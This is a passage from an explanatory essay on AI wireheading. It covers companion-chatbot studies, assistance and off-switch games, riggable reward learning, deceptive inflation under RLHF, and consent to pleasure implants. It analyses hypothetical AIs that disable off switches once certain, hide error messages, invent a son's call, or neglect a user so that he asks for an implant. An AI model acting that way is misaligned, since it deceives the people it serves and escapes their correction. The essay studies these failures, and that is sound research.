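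| What participants reported | Friendly compared with distant |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +6 points |
| Mood just after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No difference (0.00 SD) |
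| Social health after four weeks | No clear difference (+0.04 SD) |

The appeal gap shrank by about 7 points over 19 sessions, as the friendly chatbots lost 0.17 points per session and the distant ones gained 0.19. The improvement in mood also faded. Sadness at the end of conversations increased, more quickly with the friendly chatbots. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting becoming separate from liking, as in earlier research on rats and drugs. Attachment rose while enjoyment fell in 23 percent of participants, and the researchers estimated one additional such case for every 23 people given a friendly chatbot instead of a distant one.

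A larger group, 45 percent, came to like the chatbot more as they grew more attached to it, which is normal in friendships. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and 6 points on a 100-point scale is far from addiction. People preferred a moderately friendly version to the friendliest one, so they reward warmth only up to a point. The researchers placed the typical model released in 2025 fairly close to the most popular setting.

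In chatbot training, raters usually judge a reply after a single session, which is when the friendly versions in the trial had their biggest advantage. A company that relied on such ratings would overestimate how much people will enjoy a friendly chatbot a month later, and would not learn whether the conversations had done them any good.

### Companion chatbots and loneliness

Some research on companion chatbots is more encouraging. Experiments led by Julian De Freitas found that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion, and that this effect recurred over a week of daily conversations. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed students who used the companion app Replika, and a few said it had stopped them thinking about suicide. The study had no comparison group, but these reports still deserve weight, because a few points of average wellbeing matter little to someone considering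 suicide.

Longer studies find smaller effects. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The paper reports that the chatbot had no overall effect, good or bad, on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against the idea that such chatbots are inherently addictive.

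*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, for about a year, surveying 1,182 people at the start and 439 at the end. People who used the chatbots more intensively, relied on them more for companionship or confided in them more reported lower wellbeing. Differences in time spent with other people accounted for most of this link. Heavier users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others were less happy.

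These links are weak. Someone one standard deviation above average in intensity of use would score only about 0.02 standard deviations lower in wellbeing through spending less time with other people. The study was not an experiment, and its final survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing at once, so it can't show which came first. A man whose friends have died may talk to a chatbot because he has nobody else, and he would be unhappy with or without it. Almost two thirds of the original participants never answered the final survey.

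The short and long studies can both be right. If an evening chat lifts the old man's mood by two points for an hour, researchers who question him just before and just after will record that gain, while those who question him on Sunday mornings will record none. If the chats keep him away from the lunch club, researchers who come back after a year may find him worse off, even though every chat cheered him up.

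The studies also compare different things. De Freitas's team compared the companion with pastimes such as watching videos, the 21-day trial compared it with word games, and Kirk and colleagues compared a friendly chatbot with a distant one. If two activities help equally, a trial that compares them will show no effect. The results also depend on who takes part. Lonely people have more to gain from an hour of company than the general population that Kirk and Luettgau recruited, and they may have more to lose if the chatbot replaces the little company they have.

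A company could try to avoid the bias toward quick approval by rating its chatbot on how people are doing months later. Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer an optional mode trained on such outcomes. They admit that the training would be difficult, because by March the old man's mood depends on thousands of replies since January, along with his health and whether his son has called, and nobody can tell which reply helped.

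Waiting longer also brings back a problem that Carroll and colleagues proved, which is that a patient system can gain by changing a person early and collecting his higher ratings afterward. Williams and colleagues trained over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long periods improve.

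## Whether an AI that learns people's preferences avoids the failure

Training a chatbot on thumbs-ups rewards it for the thumbs-up itself, so anything that produces one will do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes treating people's responses as evidence about the goal instead of as the goal. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* gives three principles:

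1. The machine's only goal is to bring about what people prefer.
2. At first it is uncertain what that is.
3. Its ultimate source of information is how people behave, which includes what they say.

Under these principles, the daughter's AI would aim to satisfy her father's preferences instead of following an instruction to make him happy. It would have to find out what those preferences were, and his evening rating of 3 would still matter, but only as a clue to them.

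### The assistance game

Russell and three colleagues had already put the idea into mathematics in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper starts from an older technique in which a machine watches someone act, assumes that the person acts well, and works out what reward would explain the behavior. A robot that simply adopted that reward as its own would go wrong, because after watching people get coffee in the morning, it would try to get coffee for itself.

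Their version, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot, who both see the state of the world and act on it. A fixed quantity θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. After every step both players receive the same reward, which depends on θ, so the robot does well only by giving the human what she wants. Both therefore benefit when the robot learns θ, which gives the human a reason to teach it.

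"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example of why it helps for a person to teach the robot. A woman needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that θ was above a half and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she and the robot both understand that making one of each means "about equal", she can do that, for a value of 1, and the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. The old man, likewise, would do better to explain himself to the AI than to let it watch him sit in his chair.

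### The off switch

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether this would change if the machine were uncertain about its goal. Their robot can carry out its plan at once, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or stop it.

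Suppose the household AI is considering booking the old man on a week-long coach tour. It estimates a 60 percent chance that he would love the tour, which would be worth 6 to him, and a 40 percent chance that he would hate it, which would be worth −8. The man knows whether he would love it or hate it.

| What the AI does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Books the tour without asking | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−8) | 0.4 |
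| Proposes it and lets him stop it | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0 | 3.6 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth 3.2 more than acting because the human will stop the tour only if he would have hated it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than acting immediately or shutting down, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. The robot needs no special rule to leave the switch alone, because it can learn from the human's decision. If the switch were triggered at random, the robot would usually do better to disable it or shut itself down.

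### Why it should leave his tea alone

Suppose the AI considers putting a drug in the old man's tea that would make him enter a 10 every evening. In the assistance game, the 10s would give the AI no evidence of what he wants, because it would know that the drug had caused them. It also knows that he has said he doesn't want to be drugged.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked through a starker case in an online post, *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward*. An AI can either force heroin on someone or leave him alone. The AI thinks there is a 45 percent chance that he strongly wants to avoid heroin, in which case forcing it scores −2 and leaving him alone scores 2. It gives another 45 percent to a milder aversion, with scores of −1 and 1. Even if the remaining 10 percent all went to a strong love of heroin, forcing it would have an expected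 score of −1.15 and leaving him alone 1.15, so the AI leaves him alone.

The assistance game also removes the reward for changing his desires. Since θ is fixed at the start, an AI that talked the old man out of wanting friends would still be scored on whether he had them. The drawback is that the game locks in whatever he wanted on the first day, as the initial objective did in Carroll and colleagues' comparison.

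### Learning from an addict

In the second half of Armstrong's example, the AI studies human behavior before it decides. It learns that people desperately seek more heroin after someone has forced it on them, and that other people mildly avoid it. It also assumes that people rationally pursue what they prefer. The only candidate preference that fits both facts is that a person strongly wants heroin if someone has forced it on him and mildly wants to avoid it otherwise. Under that preference, forcing the drug on him scores 2 and leaving him alone scores 1, so the AI forces it on him.

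The extra knowledge helped the AI predict people more accurately but made it serve them less well. The AI also treats the man's preference as a fixed fact that it can't influence, as the assistance game requires, so it doesn't count anything it did as manipulation.

Commenters on the post disputed what the example proves. One argued that avoiding heroin until you are addicted and then seeking it isn't obviously irrational, since the drug might only relieve its own withdrawal symptoms. The craving would then show that going without is terrible, not that having the drug is good. Another doubted that the AI makes people easier to satisfy, because addicts may want more heroin than it can supply. A third offered a case that can have the same formal structure, in which a man given one sock looks for another, but nobody thinks he has been wronged.

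The sock example supports Armstrong's argument more than it weakens it. Anyone can see that a second sock is a reasonable thing to want and that a craving isn't a reason to inject someone, but they don't get this from the pattern of behavior. An AI like Armstrong's would infer that the cocaine users who kept pressing a button they called worthless wanted what the button gave them.

### Telling a preference from a mistake

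More observation doesn't solve this problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward function, which describes what they want, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all their biases. An observer sees only the actions, and several combinations of reward function and planner could explain why the old man stays at home on lunch-club days.

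| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Quiet more than company | Well |
| Company more than quiet | Badly, because he overestimates how awkward lunch would be |
| Nothing in particular | By habit |
| To be as miserable as possible | So badly that he always does the opposite of what he wants |

For any reward function, some planner produces exactly the observed behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't help identify the person's reward function.

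When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation of someone's behavior by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They find that the simplest explanations include absurd ones, such as that everything a person does is exactly what he wants. For any sensible explanation, there is also one of nearly the same length in which he wants the opposite and always acts against his own wishes. Sensible explanations are long because they have to describe specific human errors. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) similarly point out that irrelevant changes in how a choice is presented can alter what people choose.

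Engineers usually assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard formula, in which the chance that a person makes a choice *c* is proportional to exp(β*U*(*c*)), where *U*(*c*) is the value of that choice to the person and β is how reliably the person chooses better options. Suppose β is 1 and the old man stays at home on 27 of 30 lunch-club days. The odds are 9 to 1, so the AI infers that staying at home is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 points, more to him than going to the club. If he stays at home because of nerves, the inference is wrong, and another month of the same behaviour will make the AI more confident in it.

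People do manage to tell one another's wishes from their mistakes, and often agree about which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, and that engineers would have to give these to the machine. A language model may already have many of them, because it learned from a great deal of writing in which people judge each other. Asked about the old man, it would probably suggest shyness. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the model draws on other people's judgments as well as his behavior, but it makes the result less alarming than it was in 2017. Learning from those judgments also means the AI will share common mistakes about lonely old men.

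Armstrong and Mindermann show that if an AI concludes that someone plans badly, it can serve his preferences better by overriding his choices. They add that their mathematics doesn't yet include the idea of self-determination.

### Steering the lesson

An AI that learns its goal while pursuing it may be able to influence what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) imagine a child who will pursue whichever career the parent he asks recommends. He gets 10 points for achieving the goal of becoming a banker and 1 for achieving the goal of becoming a doctor. If he knows that his mother will say "banker" and his father "doctor", he can choose his goal by choosing whom to ask. They call such a learning process riggable. Even if he loses a point for asking his mother, whichever career he ends up in, he still asks her because he ends up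 with 9 points instead of 1.

They also trained simple agents on a small grid with money in one direction and a stethoscope in the other. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent learned never to ask them. Until it asked, it treated both goals as equally likely, so it went straight for the money and credited itself with 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move). Under the goal its parents would have given it, it earned −0.1. The household AI could do the same if it thought the old man might want either peaceful evenings, which are easy to supply, or friends, which are harder to supply. If it expected him to say "friends", it would keep putting off the question.

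A well-designed player of the assistance game wouldn't do this. It would treat his answer as evidence about something already settled, so a confident prediction of the answer would count as much as hearing it. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable, and describe a way to make other learning processes uninfluenceable too. For example, an agent told to maximize whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now can write that reward itself. If its instructions instead refer to the reward that *would have been* written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by tampering. In the grid, the agent that learned this way went directly to the stethoscope.

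The repair has drawbacks. It shares the weakness of Carroll and colleagues' natural-shifts objective, under which the AI defers to whatever preferences loneliness would have given the old man. Designers also have to define everything in advance, down to what counts as "asking" and as "a parent". Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so engineers who want to correct the AI's idea of its goal along the way must accept some risk that it will influence their corrections.

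An uninfluenceable learning process also doesn't help if the AI's model of people is wrong. In theory, the AI in the heroin example was learning about something it couldn't change.

### What he cannot see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, treat RLHF as a special case of assistance in which the human can only compare two examples of the AI's behavior. Standard RLHF assumes the human saw everything that happened. In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user and an untouched computer is worth 0. A user who sees the error rates the result −5. If the assistant hides the error, the user sees an empty log, thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the assistant never tried, and rates the result −0.5. Training therefore favors hiding the errors.

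Lang and colleagues prove that when training of this kind settles on a policy that isn't truly the best one, the policy makes its results look better than they are, sacrifices some of its real results to make a good impression, or both. They call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. The invented call from the son is deceptive inflation. An AI would be overjustifying if it spent its evenings telling the old man about all the clubs it had contacted when it could have been contacting more.

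An AI would do better if it allowed for what the person can't see. If it invented a call from a man's son and the man was delighted, it would conclude only that he likes to believe his son has called. Lang and colleagues show that this correction sometimes recovers a person's preferences completely, but that in other cases no amount of feedback can. The correction also requires the AI to know what the person believes. Their model assumes the AI can't alter the person's inner state, so it covers lies about the world but not drugging people or giving them new desires.

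Something similar can happen when the AI's own sensors fail. *CIRL Wireheading*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an AI whose faulty sensors record its supervisor as choosing to stay in a situation he keeps trying to leave. The AI concludes that he likes the situation and keeps him in it. The post's author agreed with a commenter that a person acting under the influence of drugs or propaganda could be modeled in much the same way.

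### When the AI becomes sure

The off switch depended on the assumptions that the AI was unsure and that the old man chose correctly. Suppose he now chooses wrongly about the tour one time in ten, whether he would love it or hate it.

| AI's confidence that he would love the tour | Book without asking | Ask, if he never errs | Ask, if he errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
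| 80% | 3.2 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 95% | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| 100% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.4 |

Above about 92 percent, the AI does better by booking the tour without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot certain of what the human wants will defer only to a human who never errs. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Later papers support the result under other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human makes errors, a robot will refrain from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

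Engineers can't make the AI permanently doubtful, because an AI that never trusts its estimates isn't much use. Doubt also tends to shrink as evidence accumulates. Once an AI has learned all it can from a person, it has no further reason to listen to him, which critics call the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information. If the AI could learn about the old man some other way, it might disable the switch first, study his diary, and then decide for itself.

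The heroin example and the off switch also require conflicting assumptions about people. To avoid mistaking a craving for a preference, the AI has to assume that people sometimes act against their own interests. But the more strongly it assumes this, the less reason it has to wait when someone says no. Engineers need an AI that trusts a calm refusal before the drug and distrusts a craving after it, and it can't learn the difference from behavior alone.

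### What he would want if he were wiser

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should aim at people's "coherent extrapolated volition" instead of their present preferences. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. "Coherent" means that the AI acts where these idealized wishes agree. Yudkowsky meant this for humanity as a whole, but the idea is easier to test on one person.

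The proposal handles some cases well. If the old man stays at home because he wrongly expects an awkward lunch, a better-informed version of him would want to go. A craving counts only if his wiser self would endorse it. The AI also can't change the answer by influencing him, because the question is about a hypothetical version of him.

However, somebody has to decide which of his traits to correct. Without his shyness he would want to go to the lunch club, but without his need for other people, which has brought him mostly grief since the funerals, he would want to stay in his chair. He might wish to be either man, depending on the day. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and some changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. So an idealized self that hears the arguments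 in one order might disagree with one that hears them in another. Armstrong and Mindermann call earlier attempts of this kind, such as the philosopher John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, "underdefined and disputed".

Idealizing a person's preferences also weakens his refusal. If he turns down an implant, the AI can reply that he would accept it if he understood it properly, and a strict hedonist would think that may well be true. The person has no way to check the AI's calculation. His refusal decided the matter in the off-switch game, but here it counts only as a less informed opinion.

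### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that any version of a person's preferences should be an AI's target. When people need a preference, they often construct it from reasons and values, and some values can't be measured on a common scale. Most work on alignment assumes instead that people roughly maximize the satisfaction of their preferences and that an AI should help them do it.

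The old man might be unable to say whether it would be better to move to his daughter's city or stay on the street where he has lived for forty years. An offer of $100 toward the move might not settle it, though it would if he valued the two options equally. A utility function that gives each option a single number can't represent this, because it must rank one option higher or make them equal. If the move scores even slightly higher, a maximizer will start arranging it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for machines that can represent such gaps in preferences.

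Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI with standards suited to its role rather than with preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. People already expect a home carer not to drug clients in secret, to tell them the truth and to encourage their friendships. An AI held to those expectations could rule out the drugged tea without estimating θ, and a craving that developed afterward could not justify the first dose.

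A good carer still has to know that this particular man likes cards, so the AI would need to learn his preferences. The standards can also conflict. If he refuses to go out, the AI is supposed both to respect his refusal and to encourage company. And if engineers turned "good assistant" into a score for a maximizer, the AI would again be maximizing a proxy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a critical review and a research agenda, not as a decisive argument. They also question whether advanced AI has to maximize anything, and their proposal is much safer if it doesn't.

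### Experiments with language models

Researchers have begun to build assistance games around current models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the game to assistants that talk with a user and can ask clarifying questions before they act. Another language model plays the user and is told in its instructions what the user wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) study in theory how the two players could find good strategies.

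Finding out what someone wants is hard even without manipulation. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), 50 people played the assistant. Each exchanged up to 15 turns with a language model playing a shopper who had a specific product in mind, then ranked 15 candidates. They ranked the right product first in 48 percent of sessions, compared with about 7 percent expected from guessing. The rate was 67 percent for antacids and 18 percent for travel mugs, but with so few sessions per product, the differences between products may not mean much.

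These simulated users know exactly what they want, and the conversation isn't meant to change it. That is a sensible way to test whether an assistant asks good questions, but it leaves out cravings, desires a person has been talked out of, and comforting lies. The daughter therefore couldn't tell from a high score whether the AI would wirehead her father.

Whether an AI that learns people's preferences avoids the failure depends on what it learns from and what it assumes. If it learns from what the old man said and did before it began to influence him, judges his mistakes roughly as a sensible neighbor would, and remains unsure enough about his preferences to ask him, it should refuse to drug him and should stop when he tells it to. If it learns instead from the man it has already changed, or becomes certain too early, his behavior will seem to justify what it did to him.

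## Whether to honor an informed request to be wireheaded

Suppose the old man asks for the implant himself. One evening, sober and in no pain, he tells the household AI that he has read about it, is tired of missing people, and would rather be happy. Refusing would then override his wishes, just as drugging his tea would if he had not asked.

Loosemore made the same distinction when readers discussed his paper online. He objected to machines that force a dopamine drip on people who are screaming in protest. If Buddhist monks wanted an AI's help to reach a similar state, he wrote, "that is their decision". He called the questions about voluntary wireheading serious and unanswered.

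### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a person floating in a tank while electrodes make him feel that he is writing a great novel or making a friend. He picks two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. Inside the tank, he thinks it is all really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs him outside.

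Nozick expected readers to refuse the experience machine. He wrote that people want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind nor anything else. They may also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can build.

If Nozick is right about why people refuse to plug in, they care about more than how their lives feel, which counts against hedonism. That doesn't show that nobody should ever plug in. In his 1989 version of the story, Nozick set aside people whose alternative is a dreadful life, and he accepted that a limited time in the machine might be harmless or even useful. His point also doesn't show that anyone may stop a person who wants to plug in. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which introduced the machine, even says that a free society would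 let people sell themselves into slavery.

The old man's implant also differs from the machine in that it would make him feel wonderful without making him believe anything false, so he would still know that his friends were dead. The machine, unlike the implant, has to erase his memory of plugging in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, some philosophers doubt that the person inside would still be the one who made the choice.

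### Why people refuse

Felipe De Brigard tested Nozick's explanation by reversing the thought experiment. In his version, described in The Chronicle of Higher Education, a stranger tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program and asks whether you'd like to leave it. De Brigard gave different students different accounts of their real lives outside the program.

| What students learned about their real life | Share who chose to leave the machine |
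|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people cared mainly about reality, far more of them should have chosen to leave the machine. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has because one has it. People who refuse to enter Nozick's machine may be keeping the life they know. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds that they may also be avoiding a risk.

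Each scenario had only 24 participants, so 13 percent is three students. Participants would also have lost everyone they knew by leaving. Basil Smith argued that wanting to keep the people you love is a reasonable preference, not a bias. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, agrees that either explanation fits De Brigard's results.

In larger tests, reported in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers gave Nozick's original story to 79 students, and 66 of them chose reality. About a third of those who refused the machine ignored something the story stipulates, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Weijers then rewrote the story so that students chose for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and enjoyed that half more. About 55 percent chose the machine. In *Experience Machine Experiments*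 (2018), Weijers attributes 16 points of the roughly 40-point increase to removing distracting details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to dividing the stranger's past between the two lives. Preference for the status quo therefore explains about a third of the increase, or more if it also influences people when they choose for themselves.

In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr found that philosophers were about as prone as other people to misread the scenarios.

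Richard Rowland thought these results showed only that people value pleasure as well as reality. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Rowland gave 81 people a version in which a character named Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in real life, and 73 chose real life. The survey had no option for "it makes no difference", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a serious mistake. But participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Someone with a small preference for reality might still give it up for a great deal of pleasure.

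Two results come closer to the old man's situation. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not what they perceive, acceptance rose from 29 to 53 percent. In Weijers's 2018 survey, 42 percent of 140 people thought it would be best for themselves to accept a permanent place in a machine. In a second group of 101, who read that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68 percent thought so. The old man has lost most of his friends, so his request isn't as strange as Nozick's readers might think. However, both results come from questionnaires about hypothetical choices.

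### Four responses to his request

An anti-paternalist would give him the implant. Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) allows society to restrain a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. The old man is already allowed to smoke, refuse heart surgery or gamble away his pension. An anti-paternalist can think the implant is a sad way to spend his last years, tell him so, and still help him get it.

A hedonist would recommend wireheading to someone who asked for it, provided that it gave him pleasure and not just a craving. One self-described hedonist, commenting on the LessWrong post *contact with reality*, would stay in a simulated world "with little hesitation" and values truth only as a means to other things. A hedonistic utilitarian, who counts everybody's pleasure, might tell the person asking to wait. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he could add more happiness to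 the world by staying out and persuading two other people to plug in.

The best-known argument for refusing him also comes from Mill, who held that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should have no force. Mill reasoned that society leaves a man's choices alone for the sake of his freedom, and a man who sells himself gives up all his later choices. The principle of freedom therefore can't require that he "should be free not to be free". A permanent implant would also take away the old man's later choices if it left him unable to want anything else.

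The comparison with slavery is imperfect because the old man would have no master. People also accept other choices that end all later choosing, so anyone who would let him refuse heart surgery and die needs a reason to deny him the implant. One possible reason is that he can refuse surgery by himself, while the implant requires someone else to operate on him, and nobody has a duty to do that. This would justify an AI in declining to help, but not in stopping him from going to a willing surgeon.

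Others would allow the implant only if its effects are reversible. Mill's objection is then much weaker, because the implant would only interrupt the old man's choices. Nozick's tolerance for limited use of the machine fits this view. The view depends on whether the man could still choose to give up the implant once he has it.

### What a valid request requires

*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) lists conditions for valid consent. The person must be able to reason about what he is agreeing to, give it his full attention, and have true beliefs that include the relevant facts. Whoever receives the consent must not have dominated or misled him. Consent to a hernia operation can usually meet these conditions, but an implant that changes what a person feels and wants makes each condition harder to meet.

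**Information.** L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences can't be judged in advance, because a person has to have them to know what they are like and may come out caring about different things. Her example is a chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have done it all say they love it, but the change may have altered what they value. Similarly, the old man could interview a hundred people with implants, hear only praise, and still not know whether he would agree with them as he is today. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover the new life for its own sake. That is a reasonable basis for trying the implant, but a weak one for accepting it permanently.

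He would also need to know how long the implant lasts, what else it does, and who repairs it. Nozick's thought experiment assumes that the machine works, but a patient considering a real implant has good reason to worry that it might break down.

**Competence.** In Weijers's 2018 survey, people who had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to accept the machine. The link may be due to chance, because he tested many variables at once and had not yet corrected for that. If it is real, the people with the most to gain are also the ones whose judgment a doctor would most want to check. Doctors could treat the old man's low mood first and ask him again afterward. But if they took the request itself as proof of incompetence, they could never find anyone competent to make it, even though wanting relief from a miserable life is not a confusion.

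**Freedom from the AI's influence.** A commenter objected to Loosemore's exception for the monks, writing that a clever enough AI wouldn't need force because it could bring everyone else to want the same thing. Loosemore answered that people would refuse such "choice engineering" if the AI asked them about it beforehand, and that his checking code would make it ask. The commenter doubted that people would understand the question. He added that they might agree to slightly tastier food, then to something tastier still, and reach wireheading by steps they had approved.

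*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) raises a similar problem about a company that engineers an AI to consent to how the company treats it. The AI's consent can't have authorized the engineering, because the engineering came first. Likewise, if the household AI has spent a year shaping what the old man wants, his request to be wireheaded can't excuse that shaping.

The AI could also get him to ask for the implant without persuading him of anything. Suppose it may install the implant only if he asks, and its score is the sum of his evening ratings over ten years. He rates every evening 10 with the implant. If he doesn't ask for it after the first 60 days, he rates every later evening 7.

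| What the AI does for the first 60 days | Rating during those days | Chance that he then asks | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets him to the lunch club | 7 | 1% | about 25,660 |
| Leaves him alone with the television | 3 | 40% | about 29,620 |

The AI does better by neglecting him, and it never has to lie. His request on day 61 would be sincere and, as far as anyone could tell, his own. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) makes the related point that people can lose control of their future even if no one sets out to mislead them.

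Even an honest offer can put pressure on someone. Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015), in *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, discuss limited circumstances in which patients might feel some coercion just from a doctor's offer of treatment. The old man depends on the AI for his shopping, his medicine and most of his conversation, so its offer would be hard to ignore. The AI should at least not raise the subject first.

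**Duties to others.** When researchers ask people why they would refuse the experience machine, some say they can't abandon a husband or a son. The old man has nobody to support, and people are normally allowed to disappoint their relatives. He could, for example, move to Portugal and stop answering the telephone. But if he were wireheaded, his daughter would still lose her Sundays with him, and his son might call one day and find that his father no longer cared about him.

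Such choices are harder to defend when a whole town makes them. If the residents behaved like Weijers's participants, the first pensioners to take the implant would leave the rest with fewer friends, and more of them would then ask for it. The lunch club might close. Each request could be valid, yet the last pensioners might never have asked if the others hadn't.

### What pressing the button shows

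The closest real cases are patients with electrodes in their brains. The psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a man known as B-19 a button that stimulated what Heath took to be pleasure centers, partly in an attempt to "cure" him of being gay. According to the BBC's *The science of addiction*, B-19 pressed it more than 1,000 times a session and strongly objected to losing the electrodes.

*Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a report on two other patients, had already found that people would stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, by Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, describes a 48-year-old woman whose electrode gave her erotic sensations. According to an account quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at her worst she used the device all day, neglected her family and her hygiene,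 and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged to have her access limited, but each time she soon demanded the device back.

Her demands show how much she wanted the stimulation, but her pleas for limits suggest she didn't think it was doing her good. If the old man pressed his button all day, a hedonist couldn't tell from that alone whether to recommend the implant. The patients in these cases were a few ill people with crude electrodes, and a better device might produce real enjoyment. To find out, someone would have to ask the old man how he feels, as well as whether he wants more.

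### A trial, a waking interval and a second decision

A careful clinic might handle his request like this:

1. A doctor who has no connection with the AI's makers explains the implant. The old man writes down why he wants it and what would make him regret it.
2. The implant runs for 30 days, and then a timer switches it off.
3. It stays off for 60 days. He sees his daughter and goes to the lunch club if he likes, and the AI doesn't discuss the implant with him.
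4. He decides again. If he says yes, he gets a year, followed by another 60 days off and another decision.

The timer brings him out even if he never asks to leave, which a right to withdraw can't do. A switch beside his bed would give him that right, but a man who is perfectly content has no reason to press it. The breaks also have a drawback. About 9 percent of the people who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's test said, in effect, that coming out every two years would be depressing.

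The clinic could skip the 60 days and ask him on day 30 whether to continue. But his answer may have changed since the start, from yes to no or from no to yes.

| | Before the trial | On day 30, with the implant on |
|---|---|---|
| The implant gives him joy | "A month, but not for life" | "Never switch it off" |
| The implant gives him a craving | "For life, please" | "Take it away," and then, an hour later, "Give it back" |

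In the top row, the man who sets the limit still cares about his son and the Thursday game, so he thinks spending his life in bed would waste it. By day 30 he no longer misses anybody and can't see what he would gain by getting up. Each time, he judges by the desires he has then, like Bob before and after the conspiracy theories, and adding up the scores wouldn't show which judgment to obey. In the bottom row, the man gave his first answer in ignorance, because he expected pleasure and got something else.

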